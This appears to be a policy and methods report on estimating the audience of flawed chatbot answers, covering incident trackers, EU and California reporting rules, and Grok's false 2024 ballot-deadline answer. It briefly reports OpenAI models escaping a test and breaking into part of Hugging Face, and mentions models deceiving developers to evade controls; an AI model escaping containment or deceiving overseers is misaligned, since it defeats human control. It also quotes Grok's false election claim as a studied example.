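The same arithmetic works for chatbot answers. Suppose one answer exaggerates the side effects of a blood-pressure drug, reaches five million people who take it, and persuades 0.1% of them, or 5,000 people, to stop. Another answer calls the drug a poison and persuades 5% of the people it reaches, but it reaches only 20,000, so 1,000 stop. The milder answer leads five times as many people to stop, although the other is fifty times as persuasive. The milder answer would remain more damaging as long as it persuaded more than 0.02% of its readers.

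This calculation treats everyone who stops taking the drug as equally harmed. To compare answers that cause different injuries, an analyst would also have to weight each case by severity, as incident-reporting rules do in different ways.

### The case for reporting only the audience

Small effects are very hard to measure with this method, and they matter most when the audience is huge. Suppose a researcher shows the milder answer to 10,000 patients and compares them with 10,000 who haven't seen it. If 10% of patients would stop taking the drug anyway, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, eight times the effect. Applied to five million people, the estimate would range from 37,000 fewer people stopping the drug to 47,000 more. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 690,000 patients in each group. For the more extreme answer, the original experiment would give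 a useful range of roughly 800 to 1,200 people.

Combining results from many similar items makes the estimates more precise, but the figure for any one item is then a prediction. Participants in experiments read what researchers give them, while many people on social media scroll past, and someone who reports being less willing to take a drug may still take it. If only one viewer in ten actually reads a post, the true effect per view could be a tenth of the measured one. This problem affects comparisons between posts less than it affects totals. If people scroll past both answers about the drug equally often, the milder one still does five times as much damage.

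Repeated exposure is harder to account for. In the UK study, 30 of the 112 items were fake announcements of new charges or limits on personal freedom, many imitating the voice of Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Twenty such videos might gradually make a viewer distrust the government even if a single one would change nobody's mind, and an experiment that tests one video at a time would miss this cumulative effect. But the twentieth video may also have much less effect than the first, in which case multiplying the effect of one video by the total views would exaggerate the damage.

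A developer or regulator therefore has good reason to publish the audience figure on its own. Other people can check it against platform records, and it doesn't depend on a disputed theory of persuasion. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe a century of disagreement about how much the media influence behaviour, with some researchers finding large effects and others almost none. If an official estimate said that an answer "caused 5,000 people to stop their medication", people would be likely to challenge it, and the publisher probably couldn't defend it.

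But a plain count misleads when people use it to rank incidents, because they are then assuming that every view does the same harm. That assumption is less plausible than most measured effects, and it would have ranked the West Ham error below a picture of a sports car. It is better to publish the audience with its margin of error and give the estimated effect per person separately, with the evidence for it. Readers who reject the estimated effect can then substitute their own and still use the audience figure.

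## What incident reports and laws ask about the number of people affected

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* separates the people an AI incident harmed from those it exposed to risk. In an earlier version, users could filter for incidents where either number was above 1,000 or above one million. The researchers reported that high-severity incidents exposing more than a million people "increased dramatically in 2024". Such figures would be useful to regulators because most laws on AI incidents cover harm but not exposure. However, a language model produced the tracker's figures from news reports, so they are weak evidence of how many people an incident reached.

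### How the tracker counts people

The tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near harm involving AI. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents there in March 2025, each with between one and 58 reports, mostly from the media. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

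Mylius (2025) explains the process in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms and sorts the incident into categories. It then rates the severity of each harm using only the list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had skewed its ratings. The numbers of people affected presumably come from the same process, but Mylius does not describe how the model chooses a number when the articles don't give one.

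Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale. In a later test, reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched that level. The test covered five kinds of classification, but not the number of people affected.

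The tracker's list of insights no longer includes the finding about 2024. In the current version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative mostly reports shares of incidents, such as the growing share involving fraud and scams, and calls its results indicative.

### What the rise in 2024 can show

The rise shows that the database gained more stories that the model judged to involve a million people at risk, but not that flawed outputs were reaching more people. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that the database depends on journalists and so over-represents incidents that grab attention. When entries appear also depends on the database's editors. Atherton (2026) reports that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 included older cases and a cluster from Kosovo.

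The growth of AI products could produce the same rise even if the products became no more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to 300 million a year later. If "exposed to risk" means everyone who uses a faulty product, any serious fault in ChatGPT counts as exposing more than a million people, even if only a few hundred received a flawed output. If a smaller chatbot grew from 600,000 users to two million, a fault in it would also count as exposing more than a million people, which it would not have done before.

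A few articles about whole populations can also dominate a total. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. The count was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users and one about harmful chatbot personas. In the OECD's separate incident monitor, the researchers removed duplicates and such composite stories by hand, which left one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025.

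A fairer test of the rise would measure incidents affecting more than a million people as a share of all incidents, leave out composite stories, and have people check the numbers against the original articles. The tracker's researchers do not appear to have published such a test.

### What the official schemes require

None of the main official schemes requires a developer to estimate how many people saw a flawed output.

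| Scheme | What it covers | First report due | Do reshared copies count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | People harmed, with potential harm as a separate category | No deadline | Only as a route to harm | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | Only as a route to harm | Largely postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
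| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | Serious harm and who suffered it | 2 to 15 days under the code | Only as a route to harm | Article 55 in force, code voluntary |
| Digital Services Act, risk assessments | Risks, including how widely content spreads | Yearly | Yes, on the platform itself | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and some dangerous model behaviour | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only as a route to harm | In force |

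The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm to "a person or groups of people", so one victim is enough. If nobody has been harmed yet, the event is a hazard. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces this definition and tries to align the EU's rules with it.

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The draft guidance says companies should consider the "scale and scope" of a harm when deciding whether it is serious, and that breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere with those rights "on a large scale". It gives no number for either. The Act also has a shorter reporting deadline for widespread infringements, but it defines these by the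 number of countries affected, not the number of people.

If the man with the blocked drain went to hospital after breathing chlorine, his case would qualify as serious harm to health, but there would be nothing to report if a million people saw the screenshot and nobody followed the advice. A reader who followed the screenshot and was injured might well count, since the law covers indirect harm. The draft's examples include a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI analysis. Indirect harm matters a great deal for generative AI, since Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found that most of the 499 reported incidents they studied harmed people other than the user.

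Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it would rarely cover an ordinary chatbot. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* page, an online copy of the text, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But in July the EU postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the delay covers the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems, some of which apply only from 2028. A duty to report incidents in such systems probably has little effect until those provisions apply. The Commission does not appear to have published final guidance either.

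Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under the code, reports identify the victim or affected group, which might prompt developers to state how many people were harmed, but not how many were exposed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the form that the Commission issued for these reports in November 2025.

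Developers have begun to disclose incidents to the EU, though the best-known case had no audience in the usual sense. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI informed European regulators after its models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They warn that the Act may not cover similar incidents in future.

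The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an estimate of exposure. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, including how quickly and widely illegal content can spread on their services. Its preamble suggests that they consider whether a harm could affect a large number of people. But a platform doesn't have to estimate the audience of any particular post, and X left Grok out of its assessments. Newly listed services have about four months to complete their first assessment, so ChatGPT's should be due around December 2026.

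SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cyber breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users, which would fall below both thresholds. The only trigger they found in the law that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

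In other fields, European law does require approximate numbers of people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that reports a data breach must, where possible, give the approximate number of people whose data it involved. Under an EU law called DORA, banks and other financial firms must count the clients affected by a computer failure. Gomez and colleagues list DORA's thresholds, which include more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients. A firm that can't determine the number of clients must estimate it from comparable periods.

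### Reporting before the audience has formed

The deadlines for AI incidents run from when the company learns of the incident, which may be long before most people see the output. Suppose a user complains about the drain advice and ends up in hospital. The developer searches its logs, finds 2,000 recipients and reports within 15 days. If somebody posts the screenshot on day 20, the reported figure will be less than 1% of the eventual audience of 301,500.

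A developer that learns of the fault because a screenshot has gone viral is in a better position, since large cascades on Facebook grew fastest in their first day. But most kept growing long after that, and new copies can appear at any time. Evidence is also slow to obtain. The researchers who applied for TikTok's data waited months and were then refused.

A regulator could handle this by asking for the estimate in stages, which the law already allows in principle. Article 73 lets a company submit an incomplete first report, and the data protection rules let it provide details of a breach in phases. The code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by calling for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, software manufacturers have also had to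 report serious security incidents since 11 September 2026, starting with an early warning within 24 hours.

Applied to the drain advice, the reports might look like this, assuming that each person saw the copies between one and six times on average:

| Report | Evidence so far | Estimated reach so far |
|---|---|---|
| First report, day 15 | 2,000 accounts in the logs, and copies with 40,000 views | 6,700 to 42,000 |
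| Update, day 43 | Copies now have 900,000 views | 150,000 to 902,000 |
| Final report | X confirms that 300,000 people saw a copy | 300,000 to 302,000 |

Nobody made a mistake, but the first range doesn't contain the final answer because it covers only the copies found by day 15. Every figure should therefore include a date and a list of what it leaves out, and a regulator shouldn't punish a company because an early estimate made in good faith turned out to be low.

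The developer should also ask the people who posted the most-viewed copies to save their detailed figures before X's 30-day limit expires. If the estimate grows tenfold between scheduled updates, the developer could notify the regulator immediately.

### Arguments for requiring an estimate

The best argument for requiring exposure estimates is that nobody can compare incidents without them. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones, so the total rose while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. There is some demand for such comparisons. Of the 44 AI risk and safety professionals they surveyed, 90% called the project's aims needed or greatly needed, though 29 of them had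 also been consulted on its design.

The same example shows how poor an outsider's estimate can be. Mengesha and colleagues took the rates of bad replies from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which don't represent ordinary traffic. The true number of bad replies could be far below 4 million, and the improvement may also be smaller than it was in the tests. OpenAI could make a much better estimate from its own records.

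Knowing how many people were exposed would also help regulators notice harms that are individually small. Gomez and colleagues criticise both the AI Act and SB 53 for assessing incidents one at a time, so that a million minor harms with the same cause may never trigger a report. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues treat the size of the affected population only as part of judging severity, and don't propose making it a reporting trigger by itself.

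Another argument concerns accountability, since developers can see most of the early evidence of a problem but have the least incentive to report it, as Gomez and colleagues note. Voluntary disclosure has not been enough. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database had a recorded public response from a developer or deployer since the editors began tracking responses in 2023. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and healthcare to argue that reporting can help industries learn from failures as well as hold companies responsible.

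### Arguments against

An official number may look more certain than it is, and people will repeat it without its qualifications. Even specialists do this. Gomez and colleagues write that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI's 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. They also call all 6,700 of Grok's hourly images non-consensual, although the count could not establish consent. Requiring a range instead of a single number would help, but journalists may still quote only its upper end.

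If a law attached consequences to a threshold, companies would also have a reason to choose assumptions that keep their estimates below it. With 900,000 views and a reporting threshold of 100,000 people, a company that assumed a frequency of six views per person would estimate a reach of 150,000 and have to report, but one that assumed ten would estimate 90,000 and not have to. A regulator would need to set rules for choosing the frequency or require companies to report the views as well.

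The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. The developer has to search private conversations to find everyone who received the drain advice, and many of those conversations have nothing to do with drains. To measure a detector's error rate, reviewers may have to read tens of thousands of harmless conversations. A duty to estimate could also lead companies to keep conversations longer, in case they have to count something later. A company can limit the intrusion by searching automatically, letting people read only a random sample with names removed, and giving the regulator totals instead of transcripts. Reviewers would still read some users' conversations for a purpose those users may not have expected.

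A badly designed reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for faults. The deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never searches its logs may never have to report. Fear of liability would make companies even less willing to look. The Commission has tried to reduce that fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but the contents could still embarrass a company or help people who sue it.

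On balance, the case for requiring an estimate is stronger for direct exposure than for secondary exposure, because only the developer has the records to count direct exposure. For copies on other companies' services, it would be fairer to require the developer to report only the views of the copies it has found and how it searched for them. A regulator could remove the incentive not to search by requiring some measurement all the time, whether or not anyone has reported an incident.

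### Routine measurement on Facebook and YouTube

For harms that have no clear beginning or end, such as chatbots' effects on mental health, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and report when a rate rises abnormally. Financial firms already track fraud this way, escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. Under the proposal, regulators would expect a figure every quarter, so a company that reported nothing would stand out.

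Social media companies have published routine exposure measures for years. Meta, for example, publishes prevalence figures based on labelled samples of views. For the rarest kinds of violation, it gives only an upper limit because the sample contains too few cases for a reliable estimate.

YouTube began publishing a similar measure, the *violative view rate*, in April 2021. It is the share of video views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules. To estimate it, reviewers check a sample of watched videos for violations. For the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 0.16% to 0.18%. A simple random sample would need about 650,000 views to produce a range that narrow. A company can use far fewer if it includes more of the views that its software flags as suspicious, then gives each of them less weight in the total.

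Sampling views can capture copied content without anyone having to search for copies first, because a new upload of a banned video can enter the sample just as the original can. If X sampled views of all posts and had reviewers label false chatbot answers, the result would include screenshots that no keyword search could find. Reviewers would still have to recognise that a chatbot had produced the answer, which is difficult if the screenshot shows only text.

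A chatbot company could apply the method to its own product by sampling replies. Most replies have one reader, so the share of replies that are flawed would be close to the share of direct views that go to flawed replies. The estimate would leave out views of copies elsewhere and, like Meta's and YouTube's measures, would count views instead of people.

A random sample of views would also be nearly useless for estimating the reach of a single notorious answer. Suppose a platform has a trillion views in a quarter and copies of the drain screenshot account for 900,000 of them. A random sample of 650,000 views would have a 56% chance of containing none of those copies. The developer would still need to look for the copies and add up their views.

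## Estimating the audience of Grok's false ballot deadlines

President Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 US election on 21 July. Within hours, people were sharing a false answer from Grok that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. If that had been true, the Democrats could not have put another candidate on the ballot there. Election officials later wrote that the answer had reached millions of people, but they published no count. Researchers could have made a reasonable estimate at the time, but they would have needed data from X and other platforms to narrow it.

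### The letter to Elon Musk

On 5 August the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), Steve Simon, wrote to Musk together with the chief election officials of Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington. They quoted Grok's answer, "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election", which went on to list their five states and Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas. None of the nine deadlines had passed. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *Post says there are 9 states where Biden's name can't be removed*, Jindal and Sherman (2024) put the earliest at 20 August, in Washington. Biden's name wasn't on any of the ballots, because the Democrats had not yet formally chosen a nominee.

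Only people who paid for X Premium or Premium+ could use Grok. But the officials wrote that others had captured the answer and shared it repeatedly, "reaching millions of people". Grok kept giving the answer until 31 July, ten days after Biden withdrew.

The letter contains no view counts, links to copies or explanation of where "millions" came from. A fact-check by Payne (2024), *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee*, reproduces one copy, an Instagram post of 21 July that put Grok's answer under a caption about more than 130 electoral votes "in the toilet". It does not give the post's number of views.

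News coverage repeated the figure without adding evidence, and some of it changed the meaning. The Washington Post's *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024) first says that Grok itself had shared the false information with millions of users, which would make them the direct audience. Further down, the article correctly attributes the millions to shared copies. The letter also mentions "37 million constituents" whom the false information had "impacted". Quartz describes this as the number of people the five officials serve, though it is easy to mistake for an audience.

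X changed Grok after the letter. On 21 August it told Simon's office that Grok would direct people who used election-related terms to Vote.gov, a government website, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024). The officials had asked for CanIVote.org instead, but they welcomed the change. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reports that the notice appeared above Grok's answers and did not seem to address the misleading election images that people were making with Grok. The notice also did not correct copies of the false deadlines that were already in circulation.

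### Deciding which posts count

An analyst first has to define the claim precisely enough that two people sorting the same posts would mostly agree. Grok gave the answer in several forms, so a search for one sentence would miss some of them. The Washington Post quotes a version in which the ballots were already "locked and loaded". *X's Grok chatbot is misleading voters about the presidential election* (Gallagher, 2024) includes another, with a joke about travelling back to before the deadlines. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) reports that Grok told users Kamala Harris had missed the deadline, but the answer quoted in the letter doesn't mention Harris, so a search for her name would miss exact copies of it.

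Under a workable definition, a post counts if it both states that the presidential ballot deadline had passed in at least one of the nine states and shows, quotes or credits an answer from Grok.

The second part is necessary because people were also making similar claims that did not come from Grok. Check Your Fact's *Have Democrats Missed The Deadline To Remove Biden From The Ballot* (2024) covers an X post from 9 July, twelve days before Biden withdrew, which named Wisconsin, Georgia and Nevada, none of which was on Grok's list. *Is replacing Joe Biden on the ticket 'unlawful'?* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2024) checks a third claim, that the law prevented the party from replacing Biden at all. A search for "Biden", "ballot" and "replace" could easily return all three claims.

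Posts that list the same nine states without mentioning Grok are harder to classify. Some presumably repeated Grok's answer. But Gallagher found that Grok cited a conservative commentator's X post from 21 July as its source, so the claim may have started with a person. The commentator may also have got the list from an earlier Grok answer. The order of the states doesn't show where a post got the list, because Grok listed them alphabetically, as a person might. The analyst should record these posts separately and leave them out of the main estimate.

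The definition also needs dates. Direct exposure ran from 21 to 31 July, but copies stayed online after X corrected Grok. Ending the count of copies on 5 August would make it comparable with the officials' "millions" and leave out most of the news coverage that their letter produced.

### Counting the subscribers who saw the answer

X could have counted the direct audience by searching Grok's replies from those ten days for the states' names near words about deadlines, then correcting the count for false matches and missed replies.

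The number of subscribers is only an upper limit on the audience. A Reuters report in the AI Incident Database says Musk had promised in March to enable Grok for all premium subscribers, but most of them probably never asked it about ballot deadlines. Some could still have seen the claim in Grok's news summaries, which Quartz reports had replaced X's trending section for paying users. There is no public evidence that a summary included the false deadlines, but X would have had to check, because a single summary could have reached far more subscribers than all of Grok's private answers.

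### Finding the copies

Outsiders could have searched X for copies by looking for phrases such as "ballot deadline has passed" near the names of several states. To catch screenshots, they would also have needed software that reads text in images. Alternatively, they could have started with known screenshots and searched for closely matching images, including resized or captioned versions.

For each copy, the researchers should save the address, a screenshot, and the view count at several fixed times, because people may delete a post after a fact-checker contradicts it, and X's public counter shows only the current total.

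Copies on Instagram are harder for outsiders to find and count, but Meta could have searched for them and looked up their views. According to Jindal and Sherman, the post they checked had been flagged under Meta's programme against false news, so Meta had at least one copy to match against others. Nobody could have done the same for encrypted messages, so the estimate leaves them out.

Better labelling would make future searches easier. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that criticised X over the incident, wants companies to embed markers in AI-generated content so that the public can trace its origin. Data hidden in a file would not survive a screenshot, so the marker for an answer like Grok's would probably have to be visible in the text.

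### Estimating the copies that both searches missed

Suppose the text search finds 60 copies, the image search finds 50, and 30 of those copies appear in both lists. The researchers have then found 80 different copies. They can use the overlap to estimate how many they missed, as with the false items sent to two tiplines.

The text search found 30 of the image search's 50 copies, or 60%. If it found the same share of all copies, its 60 copies are 60% of the total, so there are about 100 copies and both searches missed 20. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the general formula, which software engineers have also used to estimate how many faults remain in a large program:

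total copies = copies found by text × copies found by image ÷ copies found by both

Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance leaves a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115 copies.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the method's assumptions. The population must stay the same between searches, so the researchers should run both on the same day, before people post or delete more copies. They must also match copies correctly. If they record a cropped screenshot as two different posts, the overlap will look too small and the estimate will be too high. The method also assumes that the searches are independent and that every copy is equally likely to be found.

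These last two are unlikely to hold if both searches favour popular posts, as they will if they rely on X's search results and X ranks popular posts first. Suppose there are really 200 copies, of which 40 are popular and 160 obscure:

| | Popular copies | Obscure copies | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Found by text search | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Found by image search | 30 | 20 | 50 |
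| Found by both | 27 | 3 | 30 |

The searches again find 60 and 50 copies with 30 in common, so the formula still gives 100, half the true number. The overlap is large because both searches found most of the popular copies, and we can infer little from it about the obscure ones. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes the same problem in cancer registries. Death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cases, so comparing the two can make the registry look more complete than it is.

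The researchers can reduce this error by applying the formula to each group separately. The estimate is 36 × 30 ÷ 27 = 40 for popular copies and 24 × 20 ÷ 3 = 160 for obscure copies. Both are correct in this example, but the larger estimate depends on only three shared copies. It would have been 240 with two shared copies and 120 with four.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If the text search could not read words inside pictures, it would find mostly typed copies while the image search found only screenshots. If the two searches found 60 and 50 copies but had only five in common, the formula would give 600.

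Researchers can't tell from two lists alone whether the searches are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease-counting studies, therefore recommends at least three sources. For Grok's answer, volunteers could have provided a third list by sending in copies from their own feeds. If the image search found 80% of the volunteers' copies that the text search had found, but only 20% of those the text search had missed, the searches would clearly not be independent. Volunteers are also more likely to come across popular posts, so this check would not remove the bias completely.

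An error in the estimated number of copies may have little effect on the estimated number of views. In the example, the researchers found 39 of the 40 popular copies and 41 of the 160 obscure ones. If popular copies average 100,000 views and obscure ones 1,000, the 80 copies they found are only 40% of the total but account for 95% of the views. Even if the researchers knew the true total of 200 copies, they could overestimate the views. If they assumed the missing copies were as popular as the ones they found, they would multiply the views they had counted by 2.5 and get 9.9 million, when the true number was 4.2 million.

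### Converting views to people on several platforms

The researchers next divide each platform's views by its frequency. Outsiders would have to guess the frequency, but X and Meta could calculate it from their account records.

The audiences on different platforms then have to be combined without counting anyone twice. Suppose that a claim reaches 10 million people on one platform and 6 million on another, in a population of 50 million. If seeing it on one platform makes a person no more or less likely to see it on the other, 20% of the 6 million also belong to the audience of 10 million. That is 1.2 million people, so the combined audience is 14.8 million:

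combined audience = *A* + *B* − (*A* × *B* ÷ *N*)

where *A* and *B* are the two audiences and *N* is the population.

The true total is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely are more likely to see a political claim on both platforms. If everyone who saw the claim belonged to a group of 20 million such people, and the two audiences were otherwise independent, the overlap would be 3 million and the total 13 million. Whatever the overlap, the total must be between 10 million and 16 million.

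A survey could measure this overlap, but researchers would have to run it before people forgot where they had seen the claim or confused Grok's answer with similar rumours.

### Low, central and high estimates

Most of the inputs have no public figures, so the table below uses assumptions. The most important assumption is that researchers found copies on X with 4 million views in total. This figure stands in for a count they could have read from X at the time. The other inputs range from values that make the audience small to values that make it large.

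| Input | Who could supply it | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that received the answer from Grok | X | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Views of the copies found on X | Anyone who searched at the time | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million | Assumption |
| Multiplier for missed copies on X | Researchers, from their searches | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.8 | Low and central: assumptions. High: Facebook data |
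| Views on other platforms | Meta and other companies | 400,000 | 2 million | 6 million | Assumption |
| Views per person | X, Meta and other companies | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | Assumption |
| Overlap between audiences | A survey | As large as possible | Independent, in a population of 50 million | None | Assumption |
| **Total reach** | | **1.05 million** | **3.46 million** | **11.1 million** | |

The low multiplier for missed copies assumes that the searches found 95% of the views, as in the example of 200 copies. The central one assumes that they found 80 of 100 copies and that the missing 20 were as popular as the rest. The high one assumes that they found every large copy and no small ones. Large cascades received 54.5% of views in the study of reshared Facebook posts, so the total would be about 1.8 times the views found.

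In the central estimate, the copies on X received 4 million × 1.25, or 5 million, views from 2.5 million people, and the copies elsewhere received 2 million views from 1 million people. Subtracting an overlap of 50,000 people and adding the 10,000 who received the answer directly gives a total of 3.46 million people. Any overlap between those 10,000 and the rest is too small to matter.

This result doesn't confirm the officials' claim, since it depends on an invented view count, but the same arithmetic can show how many views the claim would require. If "millions" means at least 2 million people, and all of them were on X, the copies found there would have needed 3.2 million views under the central assumptions, or 7.6 million under the low ones. The misleading posts with Community Notes that Slaughter and colleagues studied averaged 2.73 million views each, so one or two posts that popular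 would have been enough under the central assumptions. But the median post about the 2024 election had 17 views. The claim is plausible, but it could be true only if at least a few copies became very popular.

Election officials might care mainly about voters in the nine states, which have about a quarter of the country's electoral votes. If the whole audience was American and spread across the states roughly as electoral votes are, about 900,000 of the 3.46 million people lived in one of the nine.

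### How the errors combine

The range from 1 million to 11 million is wider than necessary, because its endpoints require every input to be wrong in the same direction, while independent errors partly cancel.

Suppose an estimate is the product of three factors, each of which could be three times too high or three times too low. In the worst case, the product is off by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. But if the errors are independent, they are unlikely all to be at the same extreme. An analyst can combine them by taking the logarithm of each factor, squaring these, adding the squares and taking the square root:

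ln(combined factor) = √(ln(3)² + ln(3)² + ln(3)²) = 1.90

A natural logarithm of 1.90 corresponds to a factor of about 6.7. Dividing and multiplying a central estimate of 3 million by that factor would give a range of about 450,000 to 20 million, instead of 110,000 to 81 million.

Under this rule, most of the total uncertainty comes from the most uncertain estimate. If one estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other two by a factor of 1.5, their product is uncertain by a factor of 10.7. Measuring the other two perfectly would reduce that only to 10.

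To find which input matters most for Grok's answer, the analyst can change one at a time and leave the others at their central values:

| Input changed | Total reach with its low-estimate value | Total reach with its high-estimate value |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that received the answer from Grok | 3.45 million | 3.55 million |
| Multiplier for missed copies | 3.07 million | 4.54 million |
| Views on other platforms | 2.70 million | 5.36 million |
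| Views per person | 1.75 million | 5.70 million |
| Overlap between audiences | 2.51 million | 3.51 million |

Combining these changes by the same rule gives a range of about 1.5 to 7 million. This is an approximation, since some of the quantities are added instead of multiplied. It also assumes the errors are independent, which may be wrong. For example, if the claim was especially popular among people who spend all day online, views per person and the overlap between platforms would both be high, and both errors would push the estimate in the same direction.

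Once researchers have recorded the views on X, better data on the number of views per person would improve the estimate most. Knowing that number exactly would narrow the estimated audience to about 2.3 to 5.8 million people, while knowing the views on other platforms exactly would narrow it only to 1.6 to 6.1 million. X's logs of Grok's answers would barely change the total.

In the real case, however, even the view counts from X are missing. If the copies found there had 40 million views instead of 4 million, the central estimate would rise from 3.5 million to about 25 million people. Researchers could have collected the view counts in July 2024 without X's permission. A search today could find only the copies still online, and their counts would include views since then.

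### People who saw only a correction

Some people came across the claim only in posts explaining that it was false. On the day Biden withdrew, David Becker, who runs a nonprofit that works with election officials, wrote on X that the claim about the nine states was "100% false". Becker's post, as Payne and PolitiFact quote it, doesn't mention Grok, so it falls outside the definition. But a post that showed a screenshot of Grok's answer to correct it would meet the definition, and so would a fact-check that quoted the answer and attributed it to Grok.

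Whether to count people who saw only posts debunking the claim depends on the purpose of the estimate. They belong in a count of everyone the output reached, because they saw a copy or retelling of it. But officials deciding whether to publish a correction need to know how many people saw the claim without one. The main figure should therefore exclude these readers, and a second figure should include them. People who saw both an uncorrected post and a correction belong in the main figure, because the correction may have come too late or failed to persuade them.

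Sorting the posts takes some judgement, because a person might share Grok's answer as a joke or ask whether it is true. At least two people should label each post independently, and the analyst should report how often they disagreed. Posts that present the claim as true but later receive a Community Note are especially hard to classify, because some viewers saw the note and others did not. If the analyst has a view count from about the time the note appeared, they can separate the views before the note from those after it. In Slaughter and colleagues' study, about 59% of the posts' views came before the note, so assigning all the views to either group would cause a large error.

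The estimates so far cover only posts that presented the claim as true, along with Grok's own answers. Suppose that another million people saw only debunking posts, with a range from 100,000 to 4 million. These numbers are also assumptions. The two results would be:

| Who is counted | Central estimate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the claim presented as true | 3.5 million | 1.5 to 7 million |
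| The same people, plus those who saw only a debunking post | 4.5 million | 2.4 to 10 million |

Publishing only the larger figure would make the incident look worse after a successful correction. For example, if a television programme showed Grok's answer to 10 million more people and explained that it was wrong, the total would more than triple even though nobody else had been misled.
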